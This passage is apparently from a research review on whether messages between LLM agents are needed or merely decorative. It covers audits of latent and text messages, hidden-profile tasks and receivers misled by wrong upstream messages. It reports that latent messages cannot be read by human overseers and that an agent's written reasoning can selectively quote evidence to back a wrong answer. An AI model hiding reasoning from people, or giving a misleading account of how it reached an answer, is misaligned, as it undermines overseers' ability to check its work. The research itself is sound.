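With an error rate of 1% per step, the answer is wrong 6.6% of the time for eight bits and 46% of the time for 128 bits, which is barely better than guessing.

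To test the theory's predictions on a real model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts that fixed each agent's role and the order of the messages. They compared these arrangements with majority voting, in which several agents each work on the whole input and the most common answer is chosen. On parity, combining results in pairs was the most accurate method, especially for long strings. Dividing a long document among agents kept recall steady as the document grew, while voting got worse. On chains of facts, back-and-forth lookups were usually more accurate than voting, although voting was sometimes better on the shortest chains, of four hops.

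These experiments did not test individual messages by removing or falsifying them. They also excluded models with long private reasoning, which may not follow a prescribed method. The models produced some decorative text, as they kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure in their outputs. This text made the depth rise slightly when there were many agents, although in theory adding agents should reduce it.

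Restricting what agents can write is a more direct test of how much text they need. In the reasoning part of *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each received part of the evidence for a question and had to find the answer together. In one condition they talked freely, and in the other they could send only certain types of message, such as a request for information, a piece of evidence or a final answer. With the restriction, all five models used between 45% and 73% fewer tokens, and each had a higher average score. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from 43.4 to 49.7 out of 100 while its messages shrank from 567 tokens to 155.

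Much of the free conversation was therefore decorative, or even harmful. However, the experiment had no condition without messages, and its questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset built on Wikipedia, so the models may have already known some of the answers. A short message is not always enough. In another part of the benchmark, five agents with private calendars had to agree on a meeting time. A fixed procedure for proposing and voting, together with a structured memory, raised GPT-5-nano's success rate from 1% to 42%, but the agents wrote more than twice as many tokens as in free conversation.

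### When sender and receiver have the same information

At the opposite extreme, the sender and the receiver have all the same facts. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, proved a limit on what messages can add in that case. They describe a group of agents as a network in which information enters from outside, through the user's request, documents or tools, and then passes from agent to agent until one of them takes the final action. They compare the network with a single ideal decision maker that sees everything that entered from outside and always makes the best possible use of it:

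expected loss of the network ≥ expected loss of the ideal decision maker

The agents compute their messages from the outside information, perhaps with some randomness, so the messages can't contain anything about the right answer that wasn't already in that information.

The theorem assumes a decision maker with unlimited computation, which no real agent has, so it does not show that one language model will do at least as well as a group. Suppose two agents have the same very large number, and one has spent a day finding its factors. The ideal decision maker would learn nothing from a message containing the factors, because they follow from the number, but the other agent might never find them with the computation it has available. When real agents have the same information, then, the theorem implies that messages can help only by saving the receiver computation. The receiver can check the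 factors by multiplying them, whereas the manager in the parity example cannot check a bit it is sent.

An agent that only rereads the shared material therefore cannot raise the limit, but an agent that runs a test or queries a database can, because the result is new information. Ao and colleagues point out that comparisons between groups and single agents often fail to separate the effect of new information from the effect of collaboration. If the group also has more tools or retrieves more documents, a better score may come mostly from the extra information.

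They also measure what a message loses. Let *Y* be the right answer, *B* the shared evidence and *M* the message that reaches the final agent, which sees nothing else. If the agent reports probabilities and receives a logarithmic penalty, a standard way to score forecasts, then the best it can do with the message is worse than the best it could do with the evidence by exactly

I(*Y*; *B* | *M*)

This is the information about the answer that is in the evidence but missing from the message. It can be zero for a one-line message and large for a long one, so a message's length is a poor guide to its value.

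Ao and colleagues illustrated this loss with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the question. In a chain of three agents, the first saw the question and wrote two or three paragraphs of analysis without answering it. The second saw only that analysis, and the third saw only what the second wrote. Accuracy fell to 43.5%, and in a chain of five agents it fell to 22.5%, slightly below chance. Only the first agent had the question, and the prose did not give the later ones information they badly needed, so these figures do not show the effect of adding agents that share a context.

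In a separate comparison on 50 questions, Ao and colleagues replaced the prose with four numbers, each option's estimated probability. Accuracy after three stages was 75.2% with the numbers and 58.1% with prose. This fits the idea that a receiver may need very little of a message. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the probabilities practically give the answer, and the prompt had forbidden the first prose writer to give it.

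### Groups that leave out the decisive fact

In the parity example, every agent knows what to send, but agents often don't know which of their facts the others lack. Social psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group must choose one of several options. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, but the group can identify the right one by combining the facts that each member alone has.

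*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts these tasks into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four agents must decide where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. From this shared information, East Town and West City both look better than North Hill. But each agent also has a separate piece of information. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill,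 which can still be reached by its driveway. The prompts do not tell the agents that their information differs.

HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with about a quarter of the private ones. This filter guarantees a large gap in accuracy between having all the facts and having only some before the agents talk, but a good discussion could still close it. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. Groups with divided facts were right between 8% and 22% of the time before discussion, depending on the model, so the agents needed each other's information. After discussion, the groups were right only 30.1% of the time.

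Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when given all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone were not reliably better in groups. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were among the newest families tested, so current models may do better. Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven.

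To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues forced each agent in 18 of the tasks to disclose everything it knew in its first message.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were in the discussion, the agents nearly always used them correctly. The main failure was therefore in not sharing them. Agents agreed on the option favoured by the facts they all had before anyone had mentioned the dam or the fire. Even when both agents want the same outcome, a sender may leave out a fact the receiver needs because it may not realise that the others don't know it.

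Making agents look for missing information helped. In another arrangement, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 18 tasks rose to 80%, although no one had told the agents that their facts differed. People have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

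*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different weakness in 1,620 experiments on agents with divided information. The agents actively exchanged information and organised their communication to suit the task, but then failed to combine what they had gathered. Both findings can be right, because a few sentences about a bridge and a tunnel are easy to combine once an agent has them all. On harder tasks, combining the information may become the main difficulty, and even messages with exactly the missing facts would then be decorative in practice.

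### A puzzle that agents solved in silence

A task designer can divide the information carefully and still be wrong about whether the agents need to talk. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a game in which two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into four bins. Each agent can reach two of the bins and the middle of the table. Rules such as "these two objects belong in the same row" determine where everything goes. Each agent has only some of the rules, and removing any one rule would allow more than one arrangement.

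Peng and colleagues trained small open models on example games and tested them on 300 new ones. In some versions the agents could share rules, ask about them, or both, while in another they could only move objects or pass. The best pair that could talk solved 58.7% of the games. Without communicating, Llama 3 8B solved 81.3% and Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.7%.

This was possible because the board rejects an object placed in the wrong bin, so an agent can try one place after another until the object is accepted. Each rejection gives the agent some of the information that the other agent's rules would have given, and with so few places in reach it doesn't need many attempts. The training examples also included games in which agents guessed in this way. If something rejected wrong answers in the parity task, the manager could likewise try 0 and then 1, and would never need a message.

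Silence was not always better, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

| | Agents can share and ask | No exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 27.3% | 84.7% |
| With written reasoning | 58.7% | 38.3% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that, without written reasoning or communication, the Llama models memorised patterns of moves that were likely to work. The same training helped Qwen2.5 7B much less, and it solved only 34.7% of the games without messages. Success without messages therefore depends on the model and the training as well as the board, but one success rate of 85% shows that the task can be solved that way.

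Many of the messages in the game were also redundant. Among the best agents that could share and ask, about 60% of the messages that gave information contained something the other agent already had. When agents could share but not ask, the figure was 79%. When they could share a rule only after a question about one of its objects, it fell below 1%. The sender can learn from a question what the receiver lacks, which the agents in the hidden-profile discussions didn't know.

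In a final experiment, 30 people each played with four versions of the agents, which now had a program that filtered out moves inconsistent with the known rules. People solved 91.1% of the games with silent agents and 92.2% with agents that could talk, in about the same number of steps. But the silent agents made nearly twice as many rejected placements, 3.64 per game compared with 1.92, and people found them the most confusing to play with. A rejected placement uses up only one move in this game. If a wrong attempt did lasting damage, for example by deleting a file, an agent could not safely replace a message with repeated guesses.

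## Replacing a message with one about another question

For most benchmark questions, nobody has proved that agents need to communicate. Both agents usually see the whole question, and the receiver may be able to answer alone. Researchers therefore have to test whether a message mattered by removing or replacing it. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu published a detailed method for such tests, which they tried on latent messages.

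### Messages made of numbers

When a language model reads text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and take in information from their values. The model stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid processing the same text again. In LatentMAS, the system Zhang and Emu tested, the sender works on a question without writing words, by feeding its internal numbers back in as input, for 40 steps in these experiments. LatentMAS then puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's, and the receiver continues as though it had done the sender's work itself. Both agents have to run on compatible models. Another system, Cache-to-Cache, uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for use by a different model.

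Latent messages can save time because the sender doesn't have to write out a text and the receiver doesn't have to process it. They can also hold far more information. Liu (2026) estimates in *Beyond Tokens* that a token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The receiver may still use very little of the information it gets.

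### Four versions of a message

In Zhang and Emu's audit, the sender produces a message from a question. Just before the message enters the receiver, the researchers keep it, remove it or swap it for another. The receiver's instructions, parameters and settings stay the same, and no other information passes between the agents.

| What the receiver gets | Where it comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
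| No message | | *U*(none) |
| The real message | The sender, working on this question | *U*(real) |
| An other-question message | The sender, working on a different question from the same test | *U*(other) |
| Its own message | The receiver, working on this question by the same process and with the same amount of computation | *U*(own) |

The other-question messages are about as long as the real ones. Zhang and Emu used four of them for each question and averaged the results, so that one unlucky choice would matter less. They then compared the accuracies:

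overall effect = *U*(real) − *U*(none)

other-question effect = *U*(other) − *U*(none)

content effect = *U*(real) − *U*(other)

other-agent effect = *U*(real) − *U*(own)

Adding and subtracting *U*(other) splits the overall effect in two:

*U*(real) − *U*(none) = [*U*(other) − *U*(none)] + [*U*(real) − *U*(other)]

The first bracket is the other-question effect and the second is the content effect. This split is arithmetic, so it holds for any results and does not assume that the two effects work independently. The other-question effect covers everything a message does even when it is about the wrong question. For example, a solution to a different maths problem might suggest a useful method or distract the receiver.

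The receiver's own message tests whether a second agent was needed at all. A receiver that gets the sender's message benefits from extra computation on the question, which a receiver without a message doesn't have. Suppose its accuracy rises from 60% to 70% with the sender's message. If it also reaches 70% with notes it made itself, using the same computation, it needed more work on the question but not another agent. The content effect splits in the same way as before:

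content effect = [*U*(own) − *U*(other)] + other-agent effect

The audit also measures positive signalling and positive listening. For listening, Zhang and Emu compared the receiver's probabilities for its first output token under different messages. Changes in these probabilities were a poor guide to whether messages improved accuracy. On competition mathematics, messages improved accuracy even in runs where the probabilities barely changed, while large changes on easier problems often came with no improvement.

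### What the accuracy figures hide

Zhang and Emu ran the audit on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters). They used questions from GSM8K (school-level maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). The effects below are in percentage points.

| Test and model | Questions | Runs | Overall | Other-question | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
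| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, the real message lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 1.00 point overall compared with no message. A message about another question lowered it by 6.17 points, and the real message's content recovered 5.17 of them. The 95% confidence intervals for both of these effects exclude zero. The receiver therefore used the content but didn't need the message, because it did about as well without one. A test that compared only the real message with the other-question message would have made the real message look load-bearing.

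On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different question. The interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Its lower end amounts to only one of the 240 runs that used a message about another question (60 questions with four messages each).

On MATH-500, the 8B model's content effect was only +1.88, with an interval that includes zero, but its other-agent effect was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. However, their second equation implies that the receiver did about 8 points worse with its own message about the right problem than with the sender's message about a wrong one. Most of the sender's contribution therefore can't have been knowledge about the problem. Its messages may instead have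 led the receiver to work or answer in a better way.

The samples are small, so with 40 questions and one run, 10 points is a net difference of four questions. The intervals for the 4B model's other-agent effects (−2.00 on GSM8K and +6.67 on MATH-500) include zero, as do those for all the ARC-Challenge results. The audit also cannot show that an effect is negligible, because none of the intervals for the content and other-agent effects on the two maths tests lies entirely within one point of zero. It does show that the overall effect and the content effect can differ.

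Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit of LatentMAS in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions and five runs for each combination of model and test. The content effect on GSM8K shrank to +1.52 points for the 4B model and exactly zero for the 8B model. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tests, they ruled out a content effect larger than 2.8 points, the average improvement that the developers of LatentMAS report over a text-based version.

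On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 8B model was right 64.2% of the time without a message, 74.8% with a message about another question and 75.2% with the real one. The message about another question therefore produced 10.6 points of the 11.0-point gain, and the real message added 0.4. Part of the 10.6 came from the format of the answers. The scoring program couldn't read 554 of the 2,500 answers given without a message and marked them wrong, compared with 34 of those given with the real message. Among the readable answers, the model was right more often without a message (82%) than with the real one (76%), although the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

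### Needed but unreadable

Latent messages can carry information the receiver needs, despite the small content effects on these tests. Cheng and colleagues also built a task in which only the sender saw a list matching four invented names with four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about chance.

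When the receiver was given a cache made for another question, accuracy fell to between 10% and 12%, and about 64% of its answers matched the correct answer for the other list. The receiver relied on the message and had no way to detect that it was the wrong one. When the researchers also put the correct list in the receiver's instructions, it was right every time, even with the wrong cache, so on this simple task it no longer needed the message and was not misled by a false one.

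The message in this experiment was fully load-bearing, yet a person inspecting it would have seen only arrays of numbers. Liu notes that people need additional tools to interpret such messages. This is a problem for extending the necessity argument from chains of thought to messages between agents, because a receiver can need a message that people can't read. If another channel can carry the same information, the receiver can get what it needs without any text.

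Another model may also be unable to use a latent message. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models connected by a trained interface. On competition mathematics, one receiver scored 12.0% with messages from its original sender and 0.5% without any. When the researchers replaced the sender with a different model but kept the old interface, the receiver scored 0.7%. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the version of Cache-to-Cache they tested passed on the invented names, although the receiver needed them. Even a message the receiver needs can matter only if it arrives in a form the receiver can use.

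### The same test on text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, applied similar controls to ordinary text. Both agents saw a multiple-choice question. The helper wrote relevant background knowledge without answering, and the receiver read it and chose an option. The researchers also ran the receiver with two inputs that contained no information about the answer. One was a helper's message about another question. The other was the original question with its options moved down one place, so that the text of option A became option B, and so on.

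Moving the options changed between 6.69% and 75.20% of the receiver's answers, depending on the model and the test. A message about another question changed between 4.01% and 29.77%. So the fact that an answer changed after a message is not good evidence that the receiver used the content. The counts for the largest pair of models in the main experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B helper and a Qwen3-8B receiver, show the difference on 742 school-level science questions:

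| Receiver's input | Answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | | | | 617 |
| Options moved | 137 | 48 | 66 | 599 |
| Message about another question | 68 | 31 | 24 | 624 |
| Real message | 72 | 46 | 18 | 645 |

The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The real message changed about as many answers as the irrelevant one, and only half as many as moving the options, but its changes were much more often improvements. In Zhang and Emu's terms, the overall effect was 28 questions, 7 from receiving any message and 21 from the message's content. With the smallest pair of models, the real message added 61 correct answers and the irrelevant one added 31, so about half of the gain did not depend on the content.

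These controls also cast doubt on a common argument for using several agents. Suppose someone with the answer key could choose, for each question, between the receiver's answer alone and its answer with a message, taking whichever was correct. This chooser would score higher than the receiver does either way, and developers often treat the difference as a sign that the messages contain something useful. But any input that changes answers will sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one, which the chooser can then pick. Li and colleagues matched irrelevant inputs to the real messages by the number of answers they changed. The irrelevant inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the chooser's gain over the receiver alone. Li and colleagues caution that this does not mean 76% of the real gain was unrelated to content, because the two kinds of input changed the answers to different questions.

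They mainly wanted to decide when a receiver can skip a message to save time. They measured the receiver's confidence before it saw the message, and skipped the message when confidence was high enough that, according to a statistical test, at most 5% of the skipped answers would have changed if the receiver had read the message. In four settings where text messages helped, this rule skipped 59% to 80% of the messages on new questions and kept an estimated 76% to 95% of the gain. In a three-agent system, the rule skipped the answer-checking agent on 39.9% of 2,000 questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points that this agent added.

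An average gain can therefore come from a minority of questions, with the message decorative on most of the others. In these settings, the receiver's confidence helped predict whether a message would affect its answer. Confidence failed as a predictor on GSM8K because the researchers measured it after the receiver had worked out a number and was only repeating it. The study also covers mostly small models, single messages and tasks without tools, so the percentages may not apply to agents that work together for hours.

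A message that is safe to skip by this rule may also be harmful. The rule depends only on whether the answer changes, not on whether it is correct. All the Cache-to-Cache messages that passed the test made the receiver less accurate than it was alone, so a developer who knew this would remove them.

### How much results vary by chance

Agents that use tools and talk to users produce even less stable results than agents that answer multiple-choice questions. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured this in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* after failing to find a benefit from warnings about earlier mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made two attempts at each of 100 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. If the first attempt failed, the system stored its last few actions.

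The experiment compared three setups. One ignored the stored actions, one gave the agent a summary of them at the start of the second attempt, and one attached a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored action. The store was empty on the first attempt, so none of the setups had anything to pass on, and any difference in first-attempt scores had to come from something other than the warnings.

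In the first full run, the setup with summaries still beat the one with attached warnings by 18 percentage points on first attempts, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment, the setup with summaries did 3 points worse. The cleanest comparison was between the setup that ignored the store and the one with attached warnings, because neither changed the agent's input while the store was empty. The difference was 10 points in the first run and zero in the second, or 5 points overall, with an interval from −2 to +12.

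Another copy of the model played the customer, and the model's provider offers no way to make its output exactly repeatable, so the customer's opening words could differ. The conversations could then develop differently, which probably explains much of the variation. The size of the variation depends on the task. In a smaller test with airline bookings, the differences on first attempts were close to zero.

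In the first full run, all three setups solved 54% of the tasks on second attempts. But this average includes tasks the agent had already solved, for which the store held no warnings. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy therefore propose counting only cases where there was something to communicate. Among 28 tasks that had failed in both setups, the agent then solved 14% with summaries and 29% without, but the sample is too small to tell whether the summaries did harm or the difference was due to chance.

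They estimate that reliably detecting a 5-point improvement in this setting would take about 1,000 tasks, each run under both conditions. A 10-point improvement would take about 250, and a 15-point improvement about 110. These numbers depend on how often the two conditions give different results, so they don't apply directly to Zhang and Emu's maths questions. Still, given these estimates, a 10-point effect on 40 questions looks like a reason to run a larger experiment.

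Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also list ten published improvements from coordination between agents, seven of which are smaller than 12 points. The ten come from different models, tasks and measures, so the list cannot show that any particular improvement was due to chance. Still, it illustrates why researchers should measure the variation in their own study before attributing a gain to messages.

### What a sound test must include

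To show that a receiver needed a message, a test has to compare the real message with both no message and a message about another question. The comparison with no message is needed because a wrong message can mislead the receiver, which makes the right one look useful. If that is the only comparison, an improvement in answer format can look like the transfer of knowledge. To show that a second agent was necessary, the test must also give the receiver the chance to do the same amount of work itself.

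The test should include some tasks for which the receiver certainly lacks the facts. If the real message makes no difference on those tasks, the channel or the test isn't working, and finding no difference on other tasks means little. The researchers should repeat identical conditions to see how much scores vary, and use enough tasks to detect the effect they claim. They should also count improvements separately from losses, and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

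None of this shows whether the receiver would notice that a message is false. Testing that still requires planting errors in messages about the right question, because a receiver that can see the question can often tell when a message is about a different one.

Swapping whole messages also can't show which part of a message the receiver used. Most text messages contain both an answer and an argument for it. The receiver may already have its own answer, as in the experiments of *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), where it may revise that answer after reading a message.

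## A peer's answer compared with a peer's full reasoning

After two agents answer the same question, one can read the other's message and decide whether to change its answer. In multi-agent debate, several agents do this for a few rounds and usually vote at the end. The message can contain the other agent's answer, the reasoning behind it, or both. Researchers can find out which part matters by sending one without the other.

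### Frozen first answers

*Beyond Final Accuracy*, from October 2026, makes this comparison with a procedure called Independent-Communicate-Revise. Three copies of a model first solve each question separately. The researchers reuse these first solutions in every condition, so that a lucky first attempt can't favour one kind of message. The three agents form six ordered pairs of sender and receiver. In each pair, the receiver sees the question, its own earlier reasoning and answer, and a message, then gives a revised answer that no other agent reads.

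The receiver sees either the sender's answer alone, such as the letter C, or the full response that the sender wrote after its private chain of thought. The full response explains the answer but doesn't include the chain of thought itself. A control condition, in which the receiver gets the same chance to revise but no message, measures how often a second look alone leads it to change its answer.

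The two rates that matter most concern pairs in which one agent was right at first and the other was wrong:

correction rate = P(revised answer right | receiver wrong at first, sender right)

preservation rate = P(revised answer right | receiver right at first, sender wrong)

A receiver that always keeps its own answer has a correction rate of 0% and a preservation rate of 100%, and one that always copies the sender has the reverse. The two rates average 50% in both cases, so a higher average indicates that the receiver is more likely to change its answer when it should than when it shouldn't.

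The main experiments used Qwen3-4B. On 300 MedQA questions, there were 116 cases of each kind:

| What the receiver gets | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.90% | 98.28% | 52.59% |
| The answer alone | 38.79% | 80.17% | 59.48% |
| The full text | 80.17% | 42.24% | 61.21% |

Receivers corrected 8 wrong answers with no message, 45 after seeing only the peer's answer letter, and 93 after reading its full explanation. But wrong explanations also misled them more often than wrong letters did. Of their 116 right answers, receivers lost 23 after seeing a wrong letter and 67 after reading a wrong explanation.

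Across both kinds of case, the receiver was right in 122 of 232 cases with no message, 138 with the answer alone and 142 with the full text. Most of the improvement therefore came from the answer alone, and the four further cases could easily be chance. The explanation mainly made the receiver more likely to switch to the sender's answer, which it did in 68 cases after seeing the answer alone and in 160 after reading the full text.

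The letter may have the same effect as the full text, but weaker. If a system sent the full text at random about a third of the time and otherwise sent nothing, then at the rates above it would preserve 80% of right answers, the same as the letter, and correct about 31% of wrong ones. The letter corrected 39%, but the difference is not statistically clear on MedQA or on any of the other three main tests.

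The full text led to more correction and less preservation than the answer alone on all four tests, which also covered school science, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The same happened with the larger Qwen3-8B on the two tests where the researchers tried it. In a small programming test, however, the full text raised the number of corrected programs from 16 to 21 out of 28, while the number preserved stayed at 26 of 28.

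### Why accuracy hardly moves

Despite all this switching, the full text raised estimated accuracy on MedQA only from 70.28% to 70.89%. The counts for the 120 questions that at least one agent got wrong explain why:

| First answers | Cases | Right with no message | Right with full text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 116 | 8 | 93 | +85 |
| Receiver right, sender wrong | 116 | 114 | 49 | −65 |
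| Both wrong | 436 | 11 | 2 | −9 |
| Both right | 52 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | 720 | 185 | 196 | +11 |

The other 180 questions, which all three agents answered correctly, add 1,080 cases. The researchers ran only a few of these, all of which stayed right, and assumed the rest would too. Across all 1,800 cases, the message turned 86 from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong, a net gain of 11 cases, or 0.6 percentage points.

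The first two rows have the same number of cases by design, because whenever two agents disagree and one is right, each takes a turn as the sender. Corrections can therefore outnumber losses only if the receiver can tell good messages from bad ones. The third row shows that messages almost never helped when both agents were wrong. The receiver found the right answer 11 times with no message and twice with a wrong peer's explanation. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that two wrong agents can reach a right answer by reasoning together.

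A stricter instruction made the receiver harder to persuade, but hardly any better at choosing when to be persuaded. The ordinary instruction already told the receiver to change its answer only if it found a concrete error or better-supported evidence. The stricter one told it to test each claim in the message against the question, check its own reasoning in the same way, and answer from the claims that passed. With the full text, the correction rate fell from 80.17% to 56.90%, while the preservation rate rose from 42.24% to 67.24%. The number of right answers in the 232 cases rose from 142 to 144.

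The same instruction had clearer effects on latent messages. It raised the mean of the two rates from 51% to 61% for LatentMAS, the system described in the previous section, and lowered it from 63% to 56% for another latent method. How well a receiver checks a message therefore depends on the message's form as well as on the instruction.

### Right answers lost to a wrong message

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a related arrangement in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent gives the final one. They gave the second agent everything it needed for the task, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. They hid the first agent's message, showed it, or rewrote it to support the opposite conclusion. The second agent was one of five models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, tested on one benchmark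 for writing database queries and four for answering questions from text. The first agent was mainly GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model that made many mistakes.

The researchers first identified the questions that each receiver answered correctly without the message in at least two of three runs. Across all receivers and benchmarks there were 2,667 of these, and the receivers got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong when they saw the message. The worst result was for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where it got 24 of 75 wrong (32%).

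These percentages understate how dangerous a wrong message is, because they include questions the sender got right. The sender got 92 database queries wrong. GPT-4o mini, the receiver, wrote 17 of those correctly on its own, but got 11 of the 17 wrong after reading the sender's version.

Gong and colleagues also checked 82 of the lost answers individually. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. The receiver's errors would have been more varied if the message had merely confused it. A second attempt without a message also lost far fewer right answers. On database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 17 right answers with the message and 2 without it.

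Several obvious precautions failed. Receivers still gave up right answers when they had answered before seeing the message, and when the prompt described it as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's work. An instruction to put the evidence first did not help either. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models on some questions and made others worse.

The written reasoning can make the error hard to spot. One question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa at football, and the evidence included a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly chose 2010 when it worked alone. After reading a message that gave 2005 as the answer, it quoted the passage about the league win, left out the cup win and answered 2005. A person who read only its reasoning would find a real quotation that seemed to support the answer.

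### Changing the conclusion

The rewritten messages offer a more direct test of whether the receiver follows the conclusion. These are GPT-4o mini's scores out of 100 on questions from MuSiQue, which require several facts from different passages:

| | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender was wrong (70 questions) | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| Sender was right (90 questions) | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

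The receiver had the same evidence throughout, but its score changed with the message's conclusion. On the second set of questions, it scored lower with a reversed conclusion than with no message.

The rewriting changed some of the reasoning as well as the answer, so Gong and colleagues also made a smaller edit. They took messages with a right answer and changed only the answer line and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion, so the remaining reasoning still supported the right answer. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o mini then got 12 of the 48 questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone, compared with 13 of 51 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and only 3 of 49 for Kimi K2.6. On database queries, the edit had almost no effect on any of the three models. The stated answer can therefore influence a receiver even when the reasoning contradicts it, although the effect is much weaker for some receivers and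 tasks. Full rewriting usually had larger effects, which suggests that supporting reasoning adds to the influence.

A message can also have a wrong answer but useful reasoning. As the sender, Kimi K2.6 gave wrong answers to 87 MuSiQue questions. Its messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most of the cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning and the receiver picked it out, so the reasoning was load-bearing even though the conclusion was wrong.

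When the receiver had its own evidence, seeing the message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 percentage points across receivers and tests, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. An ideal decision maker would never lose by receiving a message, because it could ignore an unhelpful one, but these receivers could not. A message the receiver didn't need is decorative, but it can still do harm by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

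Removing messages altogether is not a solution, because the same receivers often needed them on other questions. Deleting only suspicious messages helps if the benefit of removing wrong ones outweighs the loss of good ones. Gong and colleagues estimate that at least 66% of the deleted messages must be wrong for deletion to help on database queries. On one of the text benchmarks, where only 13% of the sender's answers were wrong, the minimum is 94%.

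### Removing one kind of content at a time

In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) distinguished five kinds of content in agents' messages: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer has not changed. They ran five arrangements of three agents on 4,133 questions in mathematics, question answering and code, using two Qwen2.5 models, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in the agents' messages. They then reran the systems, deleting one kind of passage before the next agent could read it. As a control, they deleted random passages of the same average length, which made little difference.

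Deleting answers from peers' messages tended to improve accuracy in mathematics, helped less in code and barely mattered in question answering. Later agents may commit to an early answer before they have checked the work. But an agent that reads the rest of a solution can usually infer the answer, so deleting it is not the opposite of sending the answer alone.

When agents worked in sequence with assigned roles, deleting the reasoning from their messages reduced accuracy in all three areas, most of all in mathematics. But when they worked in sequence without roles, deleting it from mathematics messages improved one model's results. Deleting verification also had mixed effects. It improved question answering by agents with assigned roles, while in debates about code it helped one model and hurt the other.

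The reported sizes of these effects are hard to trust. One system solved 34.88% of the code tasks. Its reported change after "unchanged" statements were deleted is +70.42, which would take it above 100% if the figure is in percentage points, yet fewer than 1% of its messages contained such a statement. The results for answers and reasoning are more credible, at least in direction, because most messages contained both.

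Chun and Ahmed then required agents to include reasoning, verification and references to earlier messages, and sent incomplete messages back for up to three more attempts. With this requirement, systems solved an average of 4% to 30% of the tasks they had failed both with and without the deletions, depending on the area and the model. They would probably have solved some of those tasks on a plain retry.

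### Debate against voting

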